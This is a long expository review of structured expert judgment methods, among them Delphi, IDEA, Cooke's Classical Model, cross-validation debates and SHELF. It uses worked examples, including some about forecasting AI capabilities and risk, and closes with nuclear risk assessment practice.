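In the Delphi method, a facilitator sends the same questions to every expert, and the experts answer separately and anonymously. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary, usually the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. Some facilitators also include the experts' reasons, especially for unusual answers. The experts then answer again and may change their answers. After a set number of rounds, or once the answers change little between rounds, the facilitator takes the median or average of the last round as the panel's answer.

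Norman Dalkey, who had helped to develop the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explains the purpose of each part in *The Delphi Method* (1969). Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, and controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk. Because the group's final answer is a median, members don't have to agree by the end.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a Delphi variant that lets experts talk to each other. Experts first investigate a question and give a private estimate. They then see each other's estimates, normally without names, and discuss the evidence and what the question means. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. The experts have only one round of discussion and don't have to reach a consensus.

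In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues asked experts estimating a quantity for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best estimate, and how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, that the interval contained the truth. They asked for the range before the best estimate so that experts wouldn't anchor on a single number and add a little on either side. For the probability of a one-off event, they left out the question about confidence.

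Suppose an expert estimates how many working days a new AI model can operate unaided. The expert's best estimate is 12, and they are 60% confident that the true value is between 5 and 25. A colleague may have given an interval with 90% confidence, so the analyst converts both intervals to a common level, such as 80%. The usual method multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by the target confidence divided by the stated confidence. Here the multiplier is 80/60, which widens the interval from 5–25 days to about 3–29. This linear scaling is crude, but the experts see the result and can correct it in the second round. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level.

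### How much accuracy improves

Dalkey ran his main experiments in 1968 with university students as the panel. The questions were about almanac facts, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. After the students saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again, the median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, further away on 51 and unchanged on 80. None of the eleven groups got worse more often than it got better, but the gain in accuracy was small and much less striking than the fall in spread.

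People might improve just because they get a second chance to think. Dalkey tested this with two groups that answered 20 questions twice without feedback, then a third time with feedback. A comparison group got feedback before answering a second time. The table shows the number of questions on which the group median improved or got worse from one round to the next.

| | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
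| Group 1, after 24 hours without feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Group 1, next round with feedback | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Comparison group, second round with feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Group 2, after half an hour without feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Group 2, next round with feedback | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Thinking again without feedback helped neither group. Feedback seems to have helped Group 2 and the comparison group but not Group 1, though differences this small could easily be due to chance.

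Later studies mostly favour Delphi. In Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Delphi did better than simply combining separate estimates in 12 studies, worse in 2 and tied in 2. It did better than ordinary group discussion in 5 studies, worse in 1 and tied in 2, but it had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from Delphi as its inventors conceived it.

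The reef study by Hemming and colleagues gives a better idea of the size of the gain with IDEA. Participants, most of them with a background in ecology, forecast things like water temperature and the density of starfish on the Great Barrier Reef. Hemming and colleagues later checked 13 of the forecasts against measurements. The table shows typical errors for the 58 people who completed both rounds and for their eight groups, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect.

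| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median group average | 0.031 | 0.027 |

Averaging improved accuracy more than re-scoring did. The typical group's first-round average was more accurate than the typical individual's second-round estimates, which were made after seeing and discussing everyone's estimates. Re-scoring reduced the typical group's error by a further 0.004. The groups' 80% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, without becoming wider.

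In the study of military aircraft by Hemming and colleagues, nine experts answered 14 questions with known answers, and their scores improved more. At first, the typical expert's 90% intervals contained the truth only 36% of the time. Eight of the nine did better in the second round, typically by 18 percentage points, and seven gave more accurate best estimates. Some of this improvement may have come from clearer questions. Several first-round questions had asked for ratios, which apparently confused people, and the organisers asked for plain numbers in the second round.

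In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested IDEA on 155 questions about world events, such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned Kurdish leader by a certain date. Most participants who changed their forecasts moved towards the actual outcome. Participants who commented more and shared more sources were more accurate, perhaps because discussion helps or because conscientious people both discuss more and forecast better.

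Neither this study nor the one on the reef included a control group that answered twice without discussion. One of Dalkey's experiments came close to separating the effect of discussion from the effect of answering again. In it, 23 people answered questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and gave a third answer privately. Feedback improved the overall median on 8 questions and made it worse on 4. Discussion then improved it on 9 and made it worse on 8, so it added almost nothing. But the questions were about almanac facts, which leave little to discuss, whereas experts on a real risk may have evidence that their colleagues haven't seen.

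### Same spread, different errors

Suppose five experts estimate how many days a new model can work unaided, and a later test shows the answer is 12. The table shows their first answers and some possible second-round answers.

| | Answers (days) | Range | Median | Error of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10, 14, 20, 26, 30 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 15, 17, 20, 23, 25 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
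| The two lowest experts drop out | 20, 26, 30 | 10 | 26 | 14 |
| The three highest experts learn that people had helped the model in earlier tests | 10, 14, 15, 18, 20 | 10 | 15 | 3 |

The spread halves in every case, but the error can stay the same, almost double or fall by more than half. An organiser who reports only that the panel converged leaves out how the error changed.

If everyone moves halfway to the median, the range of answers halves and the panel seems twice as sure, but the median stays the same and is no more accurate. The true value was inside the first range and is outside the new one. The average error of the individual experts still falls, from 8.8 days to 8.0, because the two highest answers improve by more than the two lowest get worse, so better individual scores are weak evidence that anyone has learned anything. In the reef study, 67% of a typical participant's changes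 moved their best estimate closer to the truth, but only 52% of the resulting changes in a typical group's average moved that average closer.

Dalkey's students behaved much like the experts who move halfway. The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, and the larger the change was. Students also moved further if their first answers were further from the truth, which they hadn't been told, but this effect was much weaker. As a result, the group's error was larger relative to its spread after feedback than before. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much.

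Anonymity doesn't remove all pressure to agree. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that experts may still move towards the majority, and may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of expertise when it reflects status. Confidence may also spread between participants. In the study of world events, participants gave narrower intervals after discussion, but the more active participants did not give narrower intervals than the others. Hanea and colleagues suspect that seeing other people's intervals made participants more confident.

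When panelists drop out, agreement can rise without anybody changing their mind. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* describes a Delphi panel in which two members who disagreed with a statement didn't answer the second round, which made agreement look higher than it was. A review of health studies, *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* reports that Delphi studies seldom disclose dropouts openly. But dropouts don't always distort the result. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants left after the first round, mostly because they were too busy, and their first answers had been as accurate as everyone else's.

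When discussion improves experts' answers, it often does so by clearing up a mistake. One participant in the reef study gave a best estimate of 60 starfish per two-minute survey and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. In the aircraft study, participants discovered during the discussion that one question had two reasonable interpretations, so the organisers split it. If experts disagree about the weight of autonomy because some are thinking of a ten-day scale and others a forty-day one, discussion could clear that up too.

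### People who don't move

Many people hardly change their answers. In the reef study, 14 of the 58 participants who completed both rounds changed none of their best estimates, and the typical participant changed 3 out of 13. Hemming and colleagues think people were anchoring on their first answers.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found even less movement. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events. Each person then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, two thirds of which always contradicted their own. In the condition with the most movement, people changed just over one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out.

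The lack of improvement is weaker evidence against Delphi than it sounds. People saw a majority that disagreed with them whether they were right or wrong, so the majority's view couldn't help them tell which answer was correct. Only the reasons could have helped. In a real panel, the majority would have been right at the start on eight of the ten questions, and moving towards it would usually have improved a person's answer. But the experiment does show how reluctant people are to change their answers, even when most of the answers they see differ from their own.

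Other experiments have found that people give advice too little weight compared with their own opinion. In theory, an expert who is no better informed than nine colleagues, and whose errors are independent of theirs, should give his or her own answer only a tenth of the weight. But if all ten did this, they would all end up at the panel's original average, so the average would be no more accurate than before. It improves only if the experts with better answers move less than the others.

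In Dalkey's experiments, the students who kept their answers had been more accurate in the first round than those who changed them, so when the others moved towards the middle, the group average shifted towards the better answers. In the example with five experts, if those who said 10 and 14 days keep their answers and the other three move halfway to the average of 20, the average falls to 18.4 days and its error from 8 to 6.4. Experts who refuse to change their answers may therefore help the group, provided that they refuse because they know more. That is not always the reason. In the experiment by Bolger and colleagues, people who had been less confident at the start were no more likely to change their answers, but people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were.

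### Remedies for anchoring

Delphi and IDEA both collect independent first estimates, which stops experts from anchoring on each other before forming their own views. The reef results support this approach, since most of the gain came from averaging answers that people had given alone. Later discussion doesn't seem to undo the benefit. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* finds that discussion made forecasts only modestly less independent, and that better group accuracy made up for it. However, experts who have written down an answer may then cling to it. None of these experiments tested for this effect by showing some people the feedback before they gave a first estimate.

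The evidence on whether sharing reasons improves accuracy is mixed. When Dalkey gave a group reasons as well as medians and quartiles, it improved no more than a control group that got only the numbers. Hanea and colleagues cite later work suggesting that feedback improves accuracy only if it includes the reasons behind the answers. Bolger and colleagues mention an experiment in which reasons made people much more willing to accept advice, but bad advice can be persuasive too. In their own study, one question drew persuasive arguments for the wrong answer, and far more people changed their answers for the worse than for the better.

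Another remedy is to make experts consider why they might be wrong. In the aircraft study, a facilitator asked them to think about the full range of opinions and the reasons for each, but the study didn't test this step separately. Asking for the lowest and highest plausible values is a milder version, because the expert has to imagine being wrong in both directions. Dalkey similarly asked students for a low, a middle and a high estimate. After feedback, their group median improved on 14 of 20 questions and got worse on 5, while the median of a control group that gave single numbers improved on 7 and got worse on 1. In a second experiment with 20 questions, the median improved on 10 and got worse on 1. These results are promising, but the second experiment had no control group, and the two groups in the first also received different kinds of feedback.

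Organisers could also make it harder for experts to simply move towards the group figure. Dalkey proposed telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, for example that it was higher than 80% of the others. Experts would then know that their answer was unusual, but not which number to move to.

### Agreement before and after feedback

Agreement in the first round is better evidence of accuracy than agreement after feedback. In Dalkey's data, the average error of the group median rose in proportion to the spread of the first answers, so people who gave similar answers without consulting each other tended to be closer to the truth. The correlation for single questions was only 0.26, however, and experts who all rely on the same misleading source can agree and be wrong. The link is weaker after feedback because people may have moved towards the median without learning anything.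 A panel should publish the spread of both rounds, how many people left, and why members said they changed their answers.

How much agreement a panel reports also depends on the rating scale it uses. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes a comparison of scales with three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus, and the five-point scale with a cut-off of 75% agreement produced the least.

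Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts. Health researchers use Delphi for something closer to weighting, asking patients and professionals to rate how important it is for clinical trials to measure various outcomes. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to this work, gives an example in which participants changed only a small share of their ratings after seeing other people's. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2015), in *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys*, randomly assigned participants to see either their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings, shown separately. This made no difference to how many ratings they changed or by how much. The ratings had no correct answer, so the trials can't show whether the changes were improvements.

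When members of a panel divide 100 points among AI risk factors and their weights converge, they may have reached a considered compromise or simply given way to the majority. As far as the weights express values, they can be checked the way Dalkey suggested for value judgments, by giving the same task to two similar panels that don't communicate. If the two panels' weights differ widely, the agreement within each panel depends partly on who its members happened to be. Matching weights are at least repeatable, although two panels of AI researchers might match because they share values that the public does not.

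## Track records: scoring experts on questions with known answers

Experts who share a mistake can agree closely, go on agreeing after feedback and pass every consistency test. Only a comparison with the truth will expose the mistake, so the analyst needs some questions with known answers, called calibration questions. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built the Classical Model around such questions. When the method combines experts' answers to the questions under study, it gives more weight to those who did well on the calibration questions. It works only for judgments of fact, because nobody can write a calibration question about values.

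### Scoring calibration

Calibration questions come from the experts' own field, and the experts must not know the answers or be able to look them up. An analyst might ask what percentage of a set of programming tasks a new model completed, shortly before the results come out. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 thinks the true figure has a 5% chance of being below 30, a 50% chance of being below 50 and a 95% chance of being below 70. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain the true figure with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

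One answer can't show that these probabilities are wrong, but a set of answers can. Over ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would on average have 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values in the four intervals. The analyst counts the actual numbers and calculates

*T* = 2 × Σ *n*ₖ ln(*n*ₖ/*e*ₖ),

where *n*ₖ is the actual count in interval *k* and *e*ₖ the expected one. An empty interval adds nothing. *T* is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The calibration score, as Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, define it, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large through bad luck. Statisticians call this a p-value, and here it comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

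For counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, *T* is 0.89 and the score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. For counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, *T* is 15.0 and the score is 0.002.

| Expert's habit | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Intervals a little too wide | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
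| Intervals too narrow | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Intervals much too narrow | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Median always too high | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The last expert's 90% intervals contain every true value, but the medians are all too high, and this consistent bias greatly lowers the expert's calibration score.

The score doesn't measure how far the true value is from an expert's estimates. A true value just above an expert's 95% quantile counts the same as one a hundred times larger, and an exactly correct median gets no extra credit. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give identical answers to ten questions, except that one gets four medians exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because an exact hit counts as falling in the interval below the median. Hanea and Nane say that both experts are well calibrated and that nobody should read much into the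 gap. But the Classical Model sets weights in proportion to the scores, so if the two experts' intervals were equally informative, the expert with four exact medians would get 32% of the weight and the other 68%.

Cooke (2022) accepts in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise because such differences are common. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

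### From scores to weights

An expert could get a respectable calibration score with intervals so wide that they are useless. The information score rewards narrow ones. For each question it equals

*I* = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ),

where *p*ₖ is the probability of interval *k* (0.05 or 0.45) and *r*ₖ is the share of the whole range that the interval covers. For a percentage, the range is 0 to 100. For most other quantities, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the truth, and extends it by 10% at each end. An expert who says 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who says 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. That fits Cooke's rule of thumb that halving the width of the 90% interval roughly doubles the information score.

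The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their average information score over the calibration questions. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to this product. Suppose three experts have the records in the table, their intervals are equally wide on every question, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| | Typical answer | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
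|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 80% |
| Expert 2 | 40, 50, 60 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Expert 3 | 45, 50, 55 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Calibration matters more than information because calibration scores can vary by many orders of magnitude, while information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three. Expert 3's narrow intervals therefore can't make up for how often they miss the correct answer.

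The cut-off makes the rule proper in the long run, meaning that experts can expect the highest score only if they state what they believe. The theory doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. An analyst can set it at 0.05 or 0.01, set it so low that no expert is excluded, or pick the value that gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions. Cooke says that picking the best-scoring value typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

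The analyst combines the experts' answers to a new question using a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their probability distributions. If the three experts give their typical answers, Expert 1 puts the probability that the true figure exceeds 60% at 27.5%, Expert 2 at 5% and Expert 3 at 4%. The combined probability is 23% with performance weights and 12% with equal weights.

Averaging the quantiles themselves is easier, but it can produce absurd results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. A linear pool spreads the probability over both experts' intervals.

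Experts' scores can differ widely in practice. In a case study in *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), nine specialists estimated the damage from invasive species that arrive with ships in the Great Lakes of North America. Their 13 calibration questions were about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, for which official figures came out after the interviews. Two experts had calibration scores of 0.45 and 0.10, and the other seven all scored below 0.001. Those two received 65% and 35% of the weight. On the calibration questions, their pool scored 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight pool of all nine. For the damage estimates, the two pools had similar medians, but the equal-weight pool's 90% intervals were on average 34% wider.

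### Results on the questions that set the weights

Most experts score poorly on calibration. In 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that 87 of 320 experts, or 27%, had a calibration score above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. In about one study in five, no expert reached 0.05.

Other signs of expertise are a poor substitute for testing. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other correlated with years of experience and publication records but not with performance. They also report that weighting experts by scientific citations can produce badly calibrated combined estimates.

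Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. They scored each pool as if it were an expert, multiplying its calibration score by its information score. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. The usual practice is to let an expert's weight vary from question to question with the width of the expert's interval, and these weights scored higher than equal weights in 31. In Cooke's later list of 58 studies, performance weights scored higher in 53.

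These wins are weak evidence because the analysts chose the weights to do well on the same questions used to test them. The wins show only that the method is worth testing on other questions, though a loss would have been strong evidence against it.

### Results on questions held back

Ideally, researchers would score experts on the questions their panel was set up to answer, but the true answers have almost never become available. Colson and Cooke report that they did in only two of 45 studies from before 2006, and in none of the 33 later ones.

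Researchers therefore use cross-validation, which splits the calibration questions into a training set and a test set. They set the weights using the training questions and score the pool on the test questions. Colson and Cooke put 80% of the questions in the training set. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight for training, and they averaged the results over all 45.

Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two were equally good. On average, the performance-weighted pool scored 1.44 times as high as the equal-weight pool on held-back questions, compared with 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights. The ratio on held-back questions ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 across studies. When Colson and Cooke averaged over training sets of every size, performance weights did better in 23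 studies.

Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42. They did better because they produced narrower distributions, but these were not better calibrated. On held-back questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, and a perfect assessor would average 0.5. Performance weights therefore help most when a decision depends on the width of the uncertainty, such as whether a model's risk could plausibly be high enough for the upper level.

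The gain also depended on whether the panel included a good expert. The average ratio was 2.0 in studies where performance weighting gave all the weight to the best expert, and 1.4 in the others. Across the 33 studies, the ratio did not correlate significantly with the number of experts, the number of questions, or whether the analyst interviewed experts individually or in a group.

### Errors in the best estimate

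Cooke and colleagues tested whether quantiles are useful even when only a single best estimate is needed. Using data from 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, they measured how far different estimates were from the truth. Their benchmark was the plain average of the experts' medians, which is roughly what a panel gets by asking everyone for a best guess.

| Estimate | Benchmark's error divided by this estimate's error | Reduction in error |
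|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians (benchmark) | 1 | – |
| Median of the equal-weight pool | 1.46 | 32% |
| Median of the performance-weighted pool | 1.65 | 39% |

Cooke and colleagues call the last result a 65% improvement, referring to the ratio of 1.65. Most of the improvement comes from pooling whole distributions, which requires no calibration questions. Performance weights reduce the equal-weight pool's error by only about 11%, and this comparison appears to use the same questions that set the weights.

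One question shows why pooling helps. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. A few very high medians pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both pools were close to 200.

Tests on held-back questions also provide some evidence. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis in which Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, producing 75 million predictions. The performance-weighted pool's median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight pool's in 74% of these predictions. The predictions reuse the same few questions many times, so their number adds little certainty.

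### Disputes over cross-validation

Robert Clemen first asked in 2008 whether the Classical Model's advantage holds on new questions. As Colson and Cooke describe it, he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the pool on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later applied the same approach to more studies and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40.

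Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The pool's probability of heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the missing head also gets 32%. When each of the ten tosses is removed in turn, the pool's likelihood for the ten results is only about 1% of what it was with all the data.

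The bias is real, but the example exaggerates it by making two experts err equally in opposite directions. Colson and Cooke also say that Lin and Cheng's figures differ from those of the standard software, which is a good reason to rerun the analysis. Colson and Cooke's own 80% splits still remove questions that would have counted against some experts, so a milder form of the bias may remain and the true advantage could be larger than they found. However, Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the analyses of the 33 and 49 studies. The code came from Eggstaff's group, and Thomas Mazzuchi, a member of that group, also co-wrote the analysis of the 49 studies. The data are public, so other researchers can check the results.

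Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were only luck, without splitting the questions. If they were, it shouldn't matter which expert gave which answer. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce that result in two or three studies. They estimate that the differences may be pure luck in about one panel in five.

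This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others, at least within one set of questions. But even if experts differ in skill, ten questions may measure the differences too crudely for weights based on them to help. So someone can consider equal weights at least as good without believing that the differences are luck, contrary to what Cooke and colleagues argue.

### Which questions, and what they predict

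Colson and Cooke note that removing a single calibration question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 training questions from 16. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one of these training sets, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

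An analyst can reduce this instability by asking more questions or by setting a low cut-off so that more experts' answers count. Publishing the results with each question left out in turn also helps. If dropping one calibration question changes an AI model's level, the panel hasn't settled that level.

It is harder to know whether skill on calibration questions carries over to the real question. General-knowledge questions are no use because, according to Colson and Cooke, experts do no better than other people on questions such as the population of Venice, and their answers don't predict how they will do on questions in their field. Hanea and Nane prefer calibration questions that ask for predictions about the same subject as the real question. They consider facts about that subject's past, or predictions about a neighbouring subject, reasonable, and facts about a neighbouring subject's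 past a last resort. They also advise asking calibration questions in exactly the same format as the real question, and cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

Cooke and colleagues can fairly reply that cross-validation shows performance carries over from some calibration questions to others, and that ignoring performance also relies on an untested assumption, that all the experts are equally good. But performance may not carry over to the real question, which usually has no known answer. An expert who estimates next month's test results well may understand the test but not the danger. Ten questions are also too few to check very small probabilities. They can show that an expert's 90% intervals are too narrow, but not that a one-in-a-thousand estimate should have been one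 in a hundred.

### Related questions

The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows what happens when they aren't. Suppose all ten questions ask how well different models do on programming tests, and a new training method improves every model more than anyone expected. Most of the true values may then fall in the upper intervals. The score counts each of these results as separate evidence of poor calibration, even though they share one cause, so an expert whose probabilities were reasonable can get a low score.

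In Calleo's simulations, perfectly calibrated experts answered up to 100 related questions. At a threshold of 0.05, the score should reject about 5% of these experts. It rejected between 3% and 6% when the questions were independent, but 14% with ten strongly related questions and 68% with 100. Most real studies use ten to twenty questions, so the 68% result matters mainly for analysts who try to fix the problem by adding more questions of the same kind. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, then however many there are, they can't give more information than about 15 independent questions.

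Calleo's simplest correction replaces the number of questions with an effective number. If ten related questions count as only five independent ones, *T* is half as large. The counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 then score 0.06 instead of 0.002, and Expert 3 passes the cut-off. The weights in the three-expert example change from 80%, 20% and 0% to 49%, 41% and 10%. Existing software has a setting for this, called calibration power, but analysts had no principled way to choose its value. Calleo estimates it from features that questions share, such as region and period. More refined versions of the correction reduced the share of good experts rejected in the worst case from 68% to 9%.

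Calleo then recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies, assuming rather than estimating how dependent the questions were. Without correction, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05. If every two questions counted as only one independent question, that share would fall to 53%, more than 5% of the weight would move between experts in 44% of the studies, and the expert with the most weight would change in 9%. Even if every ten questions counted as eight, more than 5% of the weight would move in 29% of the studies.

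Calleo could estimate the dependence between questions in three studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets. Each study's 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates varied with the assumptions about how the questions were related. Most experts' scores stayed low after correcting for this. In the political violence study, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 before the correction, and only one came close to 0.05 after it. So dependence makes experts look worse than they are, but most of the poor scores probably reflect real overconfidence.

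In the simulations, the corrected weights produced forecasts about as good as the ordinary ones, or slightly worse, because the ordinary score's excessive penalties mostly fell on experts who deserved them. The choice of cut-off mattered much more. When every expert kept some weight, the pools' errors on new questions were 14% to 19% lower than with equal weights. When the cut-off was chosen to score best on the calibration questions, which usually left one or two experts, their errors were at most 6% lower and sometimes slightly higher.

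Related questions also affect the evidence from cross-validation. If the same surprise affects both the training and the test questions, experts who happened to guess it right do well on both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions in the same set. The 49 studies haven't been rerun that way, so the 42 wins may overstate how well performance weights would do on a new subject.

### Equal weights

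Equal weighting is the obvious fallback when good calibration questions are hard to find, and its record is respectable. In the 33 studies, the equal-weight pool's calibration score was never below 0.04, though most individual experts scored far lower. This is because experts who are overconfident in different places produce a wide distribution when pooled. Averaging their quantiles doesn't widen the distribution in this way, and the resulting calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies. Equal weighting fails when all the experts are wrong in the same direction. In one of the later studies in Cooke's list, equal weighting scored 0.00001, but performance weighting scored hardly better, at 0.00004.

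For severe AI risks, equal weights have the advantage of counting every expert's view. Performance weights gave all the weight to one expert in 15 of the 33 studies when each expert's weight was the same for every question, and in 13 when it could vary. If that expert sees almost no chance of a disaster and several colleagues see a 5% chance, the pooled estimate will be close to zero. The colleagues may be wrong, but ten questions about ordinary quantities are too little evidence to justify ignoring them. A panel that has calibration questions can publish both the equal-weight and performance-weight results and explain any large difference.

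### Agreeing on one distribution with SHELF

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which relies on discussion instead of scores. The experts first review the evidence together, and then each privately writes down quantiles for the quantity. A facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows them all to the group. The experts explain why they differ, and then agree on one distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so they can agree without giving up their own opinions.

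SHELF can use information that a scoring rule ignores. Suppose Expert 3's interval of 45 to 55 comes from early test results that nobody else has seen. The Classical Model would still give Expert 3 no weight because of their poor track record. A SHELF group could examine the results and narrow its distribution, or it might discover that the results came from a different version of the AI model.

Experts with more status or confidence may decide the outcome, because the group settles the final answer together, whereas in Delphi and IDEA each expert gives a final answer privately. Colson and Cooke warn that methods that seek agreement can fail to overcome such group dynamics. A good facilitator can limit this, but the result then depends partly on the facilitator. Because the experts agree on a single distribution, an analyst also can't recalculate the result with one expert left out, which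 is possible with a linear pool.

SHELF doesn't require calibration questions, so its studies don't automatically build up a record like the Classical Model's. But if a SHELF group agreed on distributions for ten calibration questions before turning to the real one, the analyst could calculate the group's calibration score and compare it with the score of an equal-weight pool of the answers its members had written down in private.

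## Practice in nuclear, volcanic and ice-sheet risk assessment

Nuclear regulators were combining experts' judgments decades before anyone sought them for AI. Colson and Cooke trace the first attempt to standardise the practice to a 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The study found large differences between experts, which raised the question of how to check and combine their answers. Specialists in reactors, earthquakes, volcanoes and ice sheets now use different methods, and they still disagree about whether to score the experts.

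### Severe accidents at five reactors

In the 1980s the NRC estimated the risk of a severe accident at five American plants: Surry, Zion, Sequoyah, Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf. The final report, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), came out in 1990. Hardly any full-size reactors had ever melted, so the NRC turned to panels of specialists, each of which dealt with one part of the problem. The NRC's record of the panel on events inside the reactor vessel lists six issues, including how much hydrogen a damaged core would give off and whether heat would break a pipe before molten fuel broke through the vessel. In principle, enough measurements taken during an accident could settle all six.

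Critics had pointed out that regulators lacked clear principles for using experts. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes the principles behind NUREG-1150, such as choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases and documenting the results in full. The analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights. They then sampled repeatedly from the averaged distributions to calculate how often each plant might release radioactive material and how much harm that would do. The NRC could compare these results with its safety goals.

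*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) illustrates what equal weighting can miss with an example in which two experts give different distributions because one accepts a piece of evidence that the other considers irrelevant. An analyst who has to average the two distributions can't use the reason for their disagreement. An analyst with more freedom might decide that the evidence is probably irrelevant at very low values but might matter at moderate ones, and draw a combined curve to match. This makes better use of the experts' reasons, but the result depends on the analyst's judgment.

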